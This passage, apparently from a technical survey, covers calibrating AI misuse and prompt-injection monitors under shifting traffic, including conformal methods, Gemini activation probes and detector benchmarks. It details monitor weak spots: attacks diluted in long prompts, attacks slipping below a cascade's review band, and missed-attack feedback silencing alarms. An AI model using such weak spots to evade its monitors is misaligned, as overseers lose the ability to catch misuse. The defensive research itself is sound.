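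If one stage of a cascade fails its test, Baghi's guarantee does not cover sending all of that stage's cases to the next one, because the next stage passed its test on a different population. Sending the cases to human reviewers instead would leave the next stage's population unchanged.

Recalibration can bring the circularity back. If reviewers mostly label cases that the monitor escalated, the old threshold determines most of the data used to set the new one. The new threshold may then fit the escalated cases well, but the labels contain little information about the cases that the old threshold let through. To calibrate for those too, the developer would need reviewers to label a random sample of all traffic.

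## Reweighting calibration data when the mix of case types changes

If only the mix of case types has changed, a developer may not need new labels. The old calibration cases still represent their types, so the developer can give more weight to the types that have become more common. Bhattacharyya and Barber analyse this method, called group-weighted conformal prediction, assuming that the distribution of cases within each type stays the same.

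### The weighted threshold

For a limit on false alarms, the calibration cases are harmless ones. Let $n_k$ be the number of calibration cases of type $k$ and $q_k$ that type's share of new harmless traffic. Each calibration case of type $k$ gets a weight of $q_k/n_k$, so that all the weights add up to 1. For a false alarm target $\alpha$, the alarm threshold is the lowest value $\tau$ that satisfies

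$$\sum_i \frac{q_{k(i)}}{n_{k(i)}}\,\mathbf 1\{s_i\le\tau\}\;\ge\;1-\alpha,$$

where $s_i$ is the score of case $i$ and $k(i)$ its type. A new harmless case then stays below the alarm threshold with probability at least

$$1-\alpha-\max_k \frac{q_k}{n_k}.$$

The last term comes from swapping a new case of type $k$ with one of the $n_k$ calibration cases of its type. The new case is exchangeable with them, and the swap moves at most $q_k/n_k$ of the total weight.

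Suppose a developer has 400 harmless chat cases and 100 harmless coding cases, and coding has grown to half of harmless traffic. Each coding case now has a weight of 0.5/100 = 0.5%, and each chat case 0.5/400 = 0.125%. The ordinary 95th percentile leaves 25 of the 500 scores above it. If 14 of them are coding cases and 11 are chat cases, their total weight is 14 × 0.5% + 11 × 0.125% = 8.4%, which is the expected false alarm rate in the new mix. The developer raises the threshold until 8 cases of each type remain above it, which brings their total weight to 5%. The largest weight of any single case, $q_k/n_k$, is 0.5%, so the guaranteed limit is 5% + 0.5% = 5.5%.

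This guarantee is for all case types pooled together, so error rates can still differ between types. In the calibration data, the new threshold flags 8% of coding cases and 2% of chat cases. Separate thresholds for each type would hold under any mix, but weighting helps when there are too few cases to set them. With 50 equally common types and two calibration cases of each, no type has enough cases to set its own threshold for a 5% target, but the pooled guarantee weakens by only 1/(50 × 2), or one percentage point. Earlier bounds for weighted conformal prediction weaken by an amount that grows with $\sqrt{K/n}$, for $K$ types and $n$ cases in total, and would be useless here.

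If types with no calibration cases make up more than $\alpha$ of the new traffic, the threshold is infinite and the monitor never raises an alarm. Bhattacharyya and Barber prove that no method can avoid this without making assumptions about the scores.

They also show that a single small group can lower coverage substantially. In an example with five equally common groups and a coverage target of 80%, one group has a single calibration case and its scores determine the threshold, so coverage is only 70%. In simulations, having one case in one group and 100 in each of the others lowered coverage about as much as having one case in every group. They designed these simulations to be difficult, and expect the loss in ordinary problems to depend more on the average group size. A corrected version restores the full guarantee by using $\alpha-q_k/n_k$ as the target for new cases of type $k$, but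 the monitor must then know each new case's type, whereas the basic version needs only each type's share.

Another simulation, with five groups and 100 calibration cases, compared ways to estimate each group's old share. Counting the groups in the calibration set itself kept coverage on target, while counting them in a separate sample of 100 tended to lower it. When the shares come from the calibration set, each case in a group that happens to be overrepresented there gets a smaller weight, which corrects for the excess. The random errors in a separate sample do not cancel in this way. Estimating the new shares from $m$ cases of known type lowers coverage by at most a further $1/(m+1)$, or 0.1 percentage points with 999 cases.

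The assumption about unchanged types matters much more. Lee, Jung and Hong (2026) tested group weighting with a coverage target of 80% in *Predicting Current Outcomes From Historical Survey Data With Weighted Conformal Prediction*. The weighting reached the target when only the group shares changed, but fell well short in three scenarios where people's characteristics also changed within groups. For a monitor, that shortfall would mean too many false alarms. The weighting still reached the target in a scenario where the prediction errors had the same spread for everyone, because the change within groups then hardly affected the scores.

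Coverage can also be too high. When Lee and colleagues used older US health surveys to predict cholesterol categories in newer ones, group weighting covered about 86% of people. A method that also weighted by measurements such as body mass index covered about 84%. A monitor with that much excess coverage would raise fewer false alarms than its budget allows and probably miss more harmful cases.

### Recovering true shares from routed shares

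Group weighting requires the true share of each case type, but with a routed monitor, we can observe only the share of each route. Using route shares as weights gives the wrong answer because the mix of types within each route changes too. In the two-type example, when coding falls from 20% to 5% of traffic, the coding route's share falls from 22% to 9.25%. Weighting the routes' old harm rates by their new shares gives an overall harm rate of 8.5% among high-scoring cases, but the true rate is 6.75%.

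The developer can correct this if the router's error rates are known. The router sends 90% of coding cases and 5% of chat cases to the coding route. If $c$ is the true share of coding and $o$ the observed share of the coding route, then

$$o=0.90\,c+0.05\,(1-c),\qquad\text{so}\qquad c=\frac{o-0.05}{0.85}.$$

An observed share of 9.25% gives (0.0925 − 0.05)/0.85 = 5%, the true share.

With more types, the developer solves a system of equations. *Graph-Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (2025) writes the solution as $q=C^{-1}\tilde q$, where $\tilde q$ lists the observed route shares and $C$ is the router's confusion matrix. Each entry of $C$ is the probability that the router sends a case of a given type to a given route. The technique comes from research on label shift. Here, the "label" would be the case type, not whether the case is harmful. *Detecting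 and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* developed the technique's modern theory and credits earlier versions to Buck and colleagues in epidemiology (1966), Saerens and colleagues (2002) and Forman (2008).

The method works even with an inaccurate router if the cases within each type look the same as before, every type in the new traffic appears in the labelled sample, and the confusion matrix is invertible. With two types, the matrix is invertible as long as the router sends a different proportion of each type to the coding route.

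A poor router makes the estimate noisy, though. With the router in the example, the correction divides sampling errors in the observed share by 0.85. If the router instead sent 60% of coding cases and 40% of chat cases to the coding route, the correction would divide them by 0.2, making them five times larger. Errors in the confusion matrix also make the estimate less accurate. With 1,000 routed cases, the estimated 5% coding share has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, which more traffic would reduce. But if the developer measured the router's 5% error rate on only 400 chat cases, that adds a standard error of about 1.2 points, however much unlabelled traffic is available.

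The correction can also fail without visible signs. Suppose the router's error rate on chat has risen from 5% to 8%. The coding route then receives 0.05 × 90% + 0.95 × 8% = 12.1% of traffic. The developer, still using the old error rate, estimates coding's share as (0.121 − 0.05)/0.85 = 8.4%, although its true share is still 5%. A score map recalculated from this estimate gives a harm rate of 26.7% for high scores on the coding route, but the true rate is 18.0%.

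Some failures produce an impossible answer. For example, an observed share of 4% would imply a negative share of coding cases, so either the sample is too small or the router's error rates have changed. An estimate of 8.4% is plausible, so it would not reveal the problem. Reviewers could find it by checking the types of about 50 cases on the coding route. The developer would expect 62% of them to be coding cases, but the true figure is 37%.

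*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) compares this calculation with other methods that use the router's probabilities as well as its final choices. One, from Saerens and colleagues, finds the case-type shares that make the router's outputs most likely, assuming the router's probabilities are correct. All these methods assume that the distribution of cases within each type stays the same. Bhattacharyya and Barber leave noisy group labels to future work, so their guarantee does not cover weights based on estimated types.

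### One predictor for many mixes

Group weighting has to be repeated whenever the mix changes. *Universal adaptability* (Kim, Kern and colleagues, 2022) proposes fitting one predictor that needs no adjustment, then averaging its scores over unlabelled cases to estimate an average outcome in a new population, such as the harm rate in next month's traffic.

The usual alternative is propensity score reweighting. An analyst estimates how likely a case with given features is to come from the new population rather than the old one, then weights the old labelled cases by those odds. Each new population requires a new propensity model. Kim and colleagues call a predictor universally adaptable if, for any new population, its error is at most a small amount $\beta$ above the error of reweighting with the best propensity model in a chosen class.

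Multicalibration can provide this property. Let $f$ be the score, $Y$ the outcome and $w(X)$ how much more common cases with features $X$ have become. If the probability of harm given the features has not changed, then

$$\mathbb E_{\text{new}}[f-Y]=\mathbb E_{\text{old}}\big[w(X)\,(f-Y)\big].$$

The left-hand side is the error in the new population. The right-hand side is a weighted error in the old population. During training, the developer can make this weighted error small for every weighting function in a chosen collection. The predictor then stays accurate on average under any shift the collection can represent. Kim and colleagues' main result needs only multiaccuracy, the weaker property that concerns average errors.

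In a pure mix shift, every case of a type has the same $w$, which is the type's new share divided by its old share, so limiting the error for each type is enough. Suppose each type's error, averaged over all traffic, is at most 0.005. If coding grows from 20% to 60% of traffic, the weights are 3 for coding and 0.5 for chat, so the error in the estimated harm rate is at most 0.005 × (3 + 0.5), or 1.75 percentage points. If a type grows from 1% to 20%, its weight is 20 and the limit rises to about 10 points. As with the proxy-group bound, the guarantee is weak for types that were rare in the old data.

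If the monitor's only features are the score and the route, the relationship between features and harm changes with the mix of case types, as the two-type example showed. Averaging the old map from features to harm over the new traffic then gives 8.5%, the same wrong answer as weighting the routes. A predictor that can identify the true type from the full text of a request would give 6.75%.

*Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) gives conditions under which a predictor also stays approximately multicalibrated in the new population. Even then, the developer would have to set the threshold separately to control false alarms.

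### Adjusting the threshold as labels arrive

If labels keep arriving, a developer can adjust the threshold without knowing what has changed. As *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) recounts, Gibbs and Candès introduced the basic rule in 2021. The monitor keeps a working level $\alpha_t$ and sets its threshold so that this share of recent harmless scores would exceed it. After each harmless case, it updates the level:

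$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma\,(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target, $\gamma$ is the step size, and $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 for a false alarm and 0 otherwise. With a target of 5% and a step size of 0.02, a false alarm lowers the level by 0.019, which raises the threshold. A harmless case without an alarm raises the level by 0.001. The level therefore stays constant on average only if one harmless case in 20 triggers an alarm.

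Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *PromptShift-CRC*, give a short proof that this controls the long-run rate for any sequence of cases. Adding up the updates over $T$ cases shows that the average error differs from the target by exactly $(\alpha_1-\alpha_{T+1})/(T\gamma)$. The level cannot drift far. Below 0, the threshold becomes infinite and false alarms stop, so the level rises again. Above 1, every case triggers an alarm, so it falls. The difference is therefore at most

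$$\frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

In the example, starting from $\alpha_1=5\%$, this is about half a percentage point after 10,000 harmless cases.

The proof does not require exchangeability, so the guarantee holds under mix shifts, within-type shifts and changes in the router. But it covers only the average over time, so a monitor could meet it by blocking everything for an hour and nothing for the next 19 hours. The guarantee also does not ensure any detections.

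*The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth, 2025) extends the rule to groups. Each group has a parameter, and a case's threshold is the sum of the parameters for the groups it belongs to. After each case, the rule adjusts only those parameters. If the groups are case types that don't overlap, each type has its own online threshold. The method also allows overlapping groups and fractional membership, so a developer could use a router's probabilities as memberships, though the guarantee would then apply to the router's estimates rather than to the true memberships.

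Ramalingam and colleagues prove that a group's excess number of errors after $T$ cases grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt T$. The excess error rate is this number divided by the group's size, so rare types again get the weakest guarantee. Ignoring constants, the bound after 10,000 cases is 100 excess errors, or 50 percentage points for a type with 200 cases. In their experiments, the parameters stayed much smaller than this worst case allows, and coverage approached its target faster than with an earlier method. The guarantee requires that group membership not depend on the threshold, so it does not cover routes created by the alarm threshold.

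### What drift-aware weighting adds

Opoku and Banahene's method, PromptShift-CRC, combines online updates with reweighting. It sets each threshold from past prompts, giving more weight to those that resemble the current one. If the current prompt is unlike earlier ones, it relies on the most recent prompts instead. Since the long-run bound is the same for any weights, Opoku and Banahene measured how often the risk exceeded the threshold just after a shift, with a target of 10%.

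The table shows averages over five kinds of synthetic stream, each run 30 times. The rate after a shift covers the first 150 prompts.

| Method | Violations overall | Violations after a shift |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 66.6% | 80.2% |
| Recent prompts, no online update | 14.6% | 31.1% |
| PromptShift-CRC without the online update | 12.1% | 21.4% |
| PromptShift-CRC | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Recent prompts with the online update | 9.9% | 8.8% |
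| DtACI | 9.1% | 7.9% |

The online update produced most of the improvement, and the similarity weights added almost nothing. DtACI, an earlier method that runs many step sizes at once and gives more weight to those that work best, did better than PromptShift-CRC.

Results were similar on real model outputs, which GPT-2 wrote from prompts of varying toxicity. The violation rate after a shift was 14.4% with a fixed threshold, 9.5% with PromptShift-CRC and 9.3% with a simple online rule that used a long window of past prompts. On the synthetic streams, the shortest window had worked best. PromptShift-CRC's main advantage was that it avoided the worst window without anyone having to choose one.

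Opoku and Banahene suggest that topic similarity is a poor guide to risk. With their default settings, when the weights were computed for a prompt from the most toxic quarter, other prompts from that quarter received only 1.03 times the weight of the rest. Making the weights more selective did not consistently improve results. The experiments used small, older models and no misbehaviour monitors, and they weighted by text similarity. Weights based on known case types might help more if scores differ greatly between those types.

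On the MMLU exam questions, every online method met the 10% target, but this guarantee meant little in practice. The threshold was so high that the system would have intervened on at least 99.9% of questions.

Opoku and Banahene also tested whether their measure of drift could predict violations. On MMLU, the violation rate was 2.4 points higher in the tenth of prompts with the highest drift than in the rest, but on the GPT-2 texts it was 4.4 points lower in the highest-drift tenth. Like the distance that Rahman and colleagues proposed for tool calls, this measure would be an unreliable signal for when to recalibrate.

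### Late labels and missing labels

The basic update assumes that each label arrives before the next case, but reviewers may take days. *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (2026) and *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) handle delays by running several copies of a rule in turn. If labels arrive up to 99 cases late, 100 copies each handle every hundredth case, so each copy has its label before its next turn. But each copy learns from only a hundredth of the data, so for the update rule above, the limit after 10,000 cases would rise from half a point to about 49 points.

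*Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) keeps a single level and updates it whenever a label arrives. The delay then affects only how far the level can overshoot while labels are pending. By the same reasoning as before, the limit in the example would be about one point. Neither approach can respond to a shift until the first labels from the new traffic arrive.

*Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) studies systems that never receive some labels because they can track only a limited number of pending cases. The developer has to choose which cases to track and for how long, as well as how to set the threshold.

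Monitors usually lack labels for unflagged cases, because reviewers mostly see flagged ones. This does little harm to online control of false alarms, since every false alarm is a flagged case and reviewers can find them all. If misuse is rare, the developer can treat the unflagged cases as harmless with little error.

The same gap is disastrous for missed attacks, because they are never flagged and so reviewers never find them. Suppose the developer uses the update rule to hold the miss rate at 1%, with a step size of 0.02, and counts every unlabelled case as correct. With no errors recorded, the rule raises the tolerated miss rate by 0.0002 after each case. After about 5,000 cases, the tolerated rate reaches 100% and the monitor stops raising alarms.

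Reviewing a random sample of unflagged cases fixes the bias but makes the updates noisier. If reviewers check one unflagged case in 100, each miss they find must count as 100. The developer must then use a much smaller step size to keep the threshold stable, so the threshold responds more slowly to a shift.

Reweighting also gives distorted results when cases are labeled selectively, such as only after a monitor flags them. If a monitor flags 5% of harmless cases, and these false alarms are the only harmless cases in the calibration data, a new threshold set at the 95th percentile of their scores would flag only 5% of that 5%, or 0.25% of all harmless cases. The monitor would then raise far too few alarms, even if the case types were weighted correctly. Similarly, a router's error rates on flagged cases may differ from its error rates on all traffic.

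### Labels needed and shifts survived

| Method | Labels from old traffic | Data from new traffic | Shifts it survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group weighting | Harm and type | Type shares | Mix shifts |
| Group weighting with corrected shares | Harm, type and the router's error rates | Routes only | Mix shifts, if the router's error rates stay the same |
| Universally adaptable predictor | Harm, with features that reveal the type | Unlabelled cases | Shifts in its chosen family, if harm given the features stays the same |
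| Online adjustment | A starting sample | A steady supply of harm labels | Any shift, but only on average over time |

The predictor can handle some shifts within a case type that group weighting cannot correct. For example, if long coding requests are riskier than short ones and become more common, a predictor that is accurate for both lengths remains accurate. But if requests of the same length and wording become more dangerous, only new harm labels can reveal the change.

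A developer could also combine these methods, using corrected shares to adjust the threshold as soon as the mix changes and online updates to fix the remaining error as labels arrive.

Unlabelled traffic can reduce the need for new labels, but only under strong assumptions. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) study systems that must answer at least a set share of new questions while limiting the share of wrong answers. A monitor that must clear a minimum share of cases without human review has the same problem. They use old labelled cases to check the error limit and new unlabelled cases to check the minimum share. If the developer knows only a limit on how many times more common any kind of case has become, no method can work for every shift within that limit, however much data is available.

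Guarantees are possible if the developer fixes a list of case types in advance and nothing changes within each type, but they are much harder to obtain when the weights must be estimated. Across 1,024 simulated settings, the method certified a policy in 583 when given the exact weights and in only 8 when it had to estimate them. None of those certificates was wrong. When the method certifies no policy, a monitor's developer would have to collect labels from the new traffic.

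## Google's misuse probes for Gemini and other detectors on unfamiliar inputs

Reweighting works only if new cases resemble old cases of the same type. A deployed monitor also receives inputs unlike any in its training or calibration data, such as prompts a hundred times longer. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (January 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind built activation probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks and tested them on several kinds of unfamiliar input. Their findings informed the misuse probes that Google now runs on Gemini.

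### What the probes learned from

Gemini computes a vector of activations for every token in a prompt. The probes take these vectors from a layer halfway through the model, and a small neural network turns each vector into a token score. A pooling rule then combines the token scores into one score for the prompt. The simplest rule averages them. An attention probe instead takes a weighted average, with weights that depend on the activations, so suspicious tokens can count for more.

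The researchers deliberately kept some input types out of training and out of the data that set the alarm threshold.

| Input type | In training | Used to set the threshold | In the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short ordinary requests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Short harmless security questions | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harmless multi-turn security conversations | Yes | No | Yes |
| Long harmless coding requests | No | No | Yes |
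| Short attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Multi-turn attacks | Yes | No | Yes |
| Long attacks | No | No | Yes |
| Jailbreaks and attacks from automated red teaming | No | No | Yes |

Even the short ordinary requests differed, since those used to set the threshold were unrelated to coding and those used in the test were all coding requests.

For each probe, the researchers chose the threshold that gave the lowest weighted average of error rates. False alarms on ordinary requests had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions 2. Only ordinary requests and short attacks were available at this stage, so the third weight didn't apply, and one extra percentage point of false alarms counted as much as ten points of missed attacks.

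Unlike a conformal threshold, a threshold chosen this way guarantees no limit on either error rate, and it depends heavily on the weights. When missed attacks had a weight of 1, the design the researchers eventually selected flagged 0.2% of short coding requests instead of 0.7%, but it missed 17% of short attacks instead of 9%.

### Pooling rules for long inputs

The researchers made the long harmless prompts, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens, by adding public code repositories to ordinary coding requests. They built the long attacks in a similar way. Attention weights add up to 1, so the added code takes weight away from the request. If an attack has 50 tokens, each with 100 times the weight of a code token, it gets 5,000/6,000, or 83%, of the total weight when the prompt also contains 1,000 tokens of code. With 900,000 tokens of code, it gets 0.6%, and the prompt's score comes almost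 entirely from the code.

In the researchers' main results, the attention probe raised no false alarms on long harmless requests but missed 88% of long attacks. Some of the new pooling rules did fire too often. These results contradict the researchers' statement that attention probes fire too often on long inputs.

One new rule, MultiMax, uses the highest token score instead of an average. (If a probe computes several scores per token, the rule adds up the highest of each kind.) Surrounding code can no longer dilute an attack, but each extra token adds another chance of an accidental high score. If one harmless token in ten million scored above the threshold, independently of the others, the chance of a false alarm would be 0.01% for a prompt of 1,000 tokens and 8.6% for one of 900,000.

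As a compromise, the researchers chose a rule that takes an attention-weighted average over every ten-token window and uses the highest average. This reduces the influence of a single stray token, while an attack of several words can still fill a window.

The table gives error rates in percent. The last row is Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read each prompt and gave a verdict.

| Detector | False alarms: short coding requests | Short security questions | Multi-turn security | Long coding requests | Missed: short attacks | Multi-turn attacks | Long attacks |
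|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.1 | 11.4 | 8.2 | 0.5 | 13.7 | 63.3 | 99.1 |
| Attention | 0.3 | 10.1 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 35.9 | 87.9 |
| MultiMax | 0.3 | 4.7 | 3.3 | 7.8 | 15.3 | 30.5 | 0.4 |
| Highest window average (selected) | 0.7 | 6.7 | 11.5 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 26.3 | 3.0 |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 0.6 | 7.0 | 4.9 | 1.2 | 9.4 | 29.3 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 14.1 | 19.7 | 0.7 | 8.6 | 13.5 | 6.1 |

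The selected probe handles long prompts almost as well as the attention probe trained on them, and it avoids a 22-fold increase in training cost. Other versions of MultiMax did much worse on long harmless requests than the version in the table, and one of them flagged 82% of those requests.

A developer could also treat long prompts as a separate case type. Software can count tokens exactly, so the router would make no errors. A lower threshold for long prompts might make the attention probe usable if it still ranks long attacks above long harmless requests, but error rates at a single threshold don't show whether it does. The study has 1,014 long harmless prompts, more than the minimum of 299 given earlier for a 1% false alarm budget.

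The selected probe missed about a quarter of the multi-turn attacks in the test, and its training data had included only 41 such attacks. It also missed 42% of the attacks from automated red teaming, and the researchers acknowledge that their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the monitor. The evidence on harmless multi-turn conversations is thin. The published false-positive rates are all multiples of 1/61, so the test set apparently held 61 of these conversations, and the selected probe's 11.5% would mean it wrongly flagged seven. The 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 5% to 22%.

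The researchers also combine the test results into one weighted error, which is 3.5% for the attention probe and 5.4% for MultiMax. The attention probe therefore ranks higher, even though it misses 88% of long attacks and MultiMax catches nearly all of them. The stated weight for missed attacks is 5, but the published errors fit a weight of 2. With a weight of 5, the errors would be about 7.3% for the attention probe and 7.0% for MultiMax, so MultiMax would rank higher.

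The short ordinary requests include traffic from Google's products, with personal information removed. The long harmless prompts contain coding requests from the same traffic, but the researchers added the surrounding code. Security experts curated the short attacks, and the multi-turn conversations and long attacks are synthetic. The 0.7% false alarm rate is therefore the figure closest to a production measurement, and none of the detection rates measures performance against real attackers. If one coding request in 10,000 were an attack and the probe caught attacks at its test rate, it would raise about 77 false alarms for each attack it caught.

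### Two thresholds and a second opinion

A language model could check these alarms, but running one on every request costs more than ten thousand times as much as running the probe. The researchers therefore built the two-threshold cascade mentioned earlier. It treats a request as harmless if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and as an attack if the score is above the upper one. It sends requests with scores in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which decides.

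To find good thresholds, the researchers start with a policy that sends every request to the language model. They then gradually let the probe classify requests from both ends of its score range, labeling the lowest-scoring ones harmless and the highest-scoring ones attacks. At each step, they expand the end that adds less error per language-model call avoided. Error can fall during this process because the probe is sometimes right when the language model is wrong.

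One such cascade had a lower weighted error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. That corresponds to deferring about 2% of requests, if deferred requests cost the same as others. For the cascade with the lowest error, the researchers report a deferral rate of 8% in one place and about 3% in another. It would cost about a twelfth as much as the language model at the first rate and a thirty-third as much at the second.

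The comparison slightly favors the cascade, because the researchers plotted its costs and errors by varying the thresholds on the test data. They consider this harmless because they varied only one parameter. Most of the confidence intervals overlap, so the ranking of the cascades is also uncertain.

### When one input type drifts through the uncertain band

The deferral rate is an average over all traffic, and one input type can change it. Suppose 95% of requests are short, 5% are long, and 2% of each type fall in the uncertain band. Long requests have 100 times as many tokens as short ones and take the language model 100 times as much compute to read. The cascade then uses 2% as much compute as running the language model on everything.

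If the scores of long requests shift so that half of them land in the band, the share of requests deferred rises only from 2% to 4.4%. But the cost rises 21-fold, to 42% of the cost of running the language model on every request, because nearly all the new calls involve long prompts. An operator who planned capacity from the number of deferred requests would have far too little.

When inputs drift into the band, the language model's errors also replace the probe's. This improves detection of attacks that the probe used to clear, but it can only add false alarms for harmless requests that the probe used to clear. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged about a fifth of the harmless multi-turn security conversations in the test, so if such conversations drifted up into the band, many of their users could be wrongly blocked, though the exact number would depend on which conversations moved.

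Drift out of the band saves money but can be more harmful. Suppose 10% of the attacks of one type score below the band, 60% in it and 30% above it, and the language model catches 90% of those it reads. The cascade catches 30% + 54% = 84%. If the scores fall so that 70% are below the band, 25% in it and 5% above it, the cascade catches only 5% + 22.5% = 27.5%, because the language model still catches 90% of the attacks it reads but now reads far fewer of them.

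Harmless requests can also move above the band, where they are flagged without the language model reading them. If 2% of harmless requests are in the band and 0.1% are above it, and the language model wrongly flags 5% of those it reads, the false alarm rate is 0.2%. If three quarters of the requests in the band move above it, the false alarm rate rises to about 1.6%, while the cost of running the language model on harmless requests falls by three quarters.

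An operator can track the deferral rate of each input type without labels, and a sudden fall deserves as much attention as a rise. But these rates mostly reveal changes in harmless traffic. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, even a complete shift in the attacks' scores changes the overall deferral rate by at most 0.01 percentage points. To detect such a shift, the operator would have to regularly run test attacks of each input type through the cascade, or send a random sample of low-scoring requests to the language model.

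### Opposite failures behind one F1 score

A change of subject can hurt a detector's accuracy as much as a change of length. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested prompt-injection detectors on medical, legal, financial and programming text, with 250 harmless texts and 250 attacks in each domain. They had trained two of the detectors on the same general data. One was DistilBERT, a small language model, and the other relies on the frequencies of words and word pairs.

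| Domain | DistilBERT: false alarms | DistilBERT: attacks caught | Word frequencies: false alarms | Word frequencies: attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0.2 | 99.9 | 0.0 | 98.8 |
| Legal | 25.4 | 99.2 | 25.2 | 96.8 |
| Finance | 1.0 | 100 | 1.2 | 99.6 |
| Code | 2.9 | 43.5 | 0.4 | 91.6 |

DistilBERT missed more than half the attacks in code. The word-frequency detector caught most of those but flagged a quarter of harmless legal texts. DistilBERT also flagged too many harmless legal texts, though the rate varied between training runs with a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points.

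DistilBERT's F1 score across the four domains is 0.889, but detectors with the same F1 can make different kinds of errors. On a test set of 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless texts, a detector that catches 800 attacks, misses 200, and raises no false alarms has an F1 of 1,600/1,800, or 0.889. A detector that catches all 1,000 attacks but also blocks 250 harmless texts has an F1 of 2,000/2,250, which is also 0.889.

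The scores are equal only because attacks make up half the test. With 1,000 attacks among 100,000 texts, the first detector's F1 is still 0.889, while the second's falls to 0.075. Shire and Kim make a similar calculation for their best detector, DeBERTa, which had an F1 of 0.988 on familiar data. They find that 89% of its alarms would be correct if one input in ten were an attack, but only 7% if one in 1,000 were.

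No shared threshold can fix both failures, because DistilBERT would need a lower threshold for code and a higher one for legal text. Shire and Kim did not test separate thresholds, but they suggest setting them by an input's source or format. They warn that attackers may control the format and could use it to get a more lenient threshold.

Separate thresholds would not help where the detector ranks cases badly within a type. Shire and Kim collected 872 harmless prompts about security, system prompts or similar subjects from public sources. DeBERTa flagged 31% of them. In one training run, it gave scores above 0.9 to about a third of the prompts in a harmless security-related set that included some the researchers wrote. No threshold lowered the false alarm rate on the public prompts to 10% while keeping F1 at 0.95 or higher. The lowest rate DeBERTa could reach with F1 that high averaged 23%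 over five training runs.

Temperature scaling, which rescales scores without changing their order, cut DeBERTa's calibration error from 1.1% to 0.5%. It left false alarms unchanged because it never moves a score across 0.5, which was the threshold.

Extra training data helped only with similar prompts. After Shire and Kim added 419 harmless security prompts of the kind they had written themselves, DeBERTa's false alarm rate fell from 48% to 0.1% on other prompts of that kind, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the public prompts. A developer who tested only on prompts from the same writers would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved.

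The figures in *PIDS-Bench* do not estimate error rates in production. The harmless texts in the four domains come from real collections such as court cases and published code, but a language model wrote the attacks. The researchers also chose the security prompts to be difficult, so a service that rarely receives such questions would have far fewer false alarms.

### Holding out whole datasets

Developers often test a detector on cases set aside at random from its training datasets, so the test cases share the format, subject and writing style of the training cases. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much this matters by leaving out each dataset in turn, training on the rest and testing on the one left out.

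The benchmark combined 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, and the main detector was a linear probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. Its AUROC fell from 0.996 with random splits to 0.912 with whole datasets held out. AUROC also fell by 8 to 16.5 points for three other language models.

The likely reason is that the probe can often classify a prompt by recognising which dataset it came from, since six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless prompts. A second classifier, trained on the same activations to identify the source dataset, was right 89% of the time. However, datasets with both kinds of prompt also had large drops, so single-class datasets are not the whole explanation. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, including reweighting the training data, and none came close to closing the gap.

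Accuracy fell much more on some datasets than on others, from 94.5% to 69.1% on one but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another. At a threshold of 0.5, the probe flagged 0.4% of a set of harmless general instructions but 17.4% of harmless business emails. The threshold with the best F1 ranged from 0.01 on two datasets to 0.73 on a third. Gao's threshold failed on new tasks from the same benchmark, AgentDojo, and these results suggest that a threshold carried over to an entirely new source could be much further off.

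Results also depended on the model that supplied the activations. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 99% of the attacks in InjecAgent, while one on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. A developer who replaces the monitored model therefore can't assume that a probe built the same way will catch the same attacks.

Testing on a held-out dataset still uses benchmark data rather than real traffic. Fomin notes that if the datasets resemble each other more than they resemble real traffic, the test will overstate the detector's performance. If they differ from real traffic in other ways, the test could overstate or understate it. A developer with production logs could similarly hold out a whole product, customer or month.

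### Typos and appended instructions

Typing errors can also make an input unfamiliar without changing its type or meaning. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) added an average of 3.3 ordinary errors, such as a neighbouring key or a missing full stop, to each prompt. Their basic probe reads the activations at a single position, the end of the user's message. With the false alarm rate held at 1%, its detection rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, while its AUROC fell by only about half a point.

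Resetting the threshold did not repair the damage, because the typos had made the scores of attacks and harmless prompts overlap more. A typo sharply changes the direction of the activations at the affected token, but the effect falls below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens. But most of the typos were near the end of the message, where the probe reads.

Probes that pool over the whole message lost at most half a point. But with a typo in every second word, a probe that averages over all tokens lost 17 points, while the attention and MultiMax probes lost about 4. As with long inputs, the best pooling rule depends on whether the disturbance is in one place or everywhere. David and colleagues intended both as stress tests and do not claim that people normally type this badly.

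They found a simple remedy for the single-position probe. They add about 30 tokens of fixed text after the user's message, read the probe at the end of that text, and discard the text before the model answers. After retraining, the probe lost only 0.6 points to the first kind of typo.

*Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) tested what the added text should say, using three language models and holding out whole datasets across 13 benchmarks. An instruction to classify the message raised the average AUROC by up to about 4 points over no added text, and improved results for 22 of 27 model-dataset combinations. Asking the model to choose between the meaningless labels "A" and "B" improved ranking about as much as asking whether the message was malicious. The gains were small for the Qwen model, which already ranked cases well.

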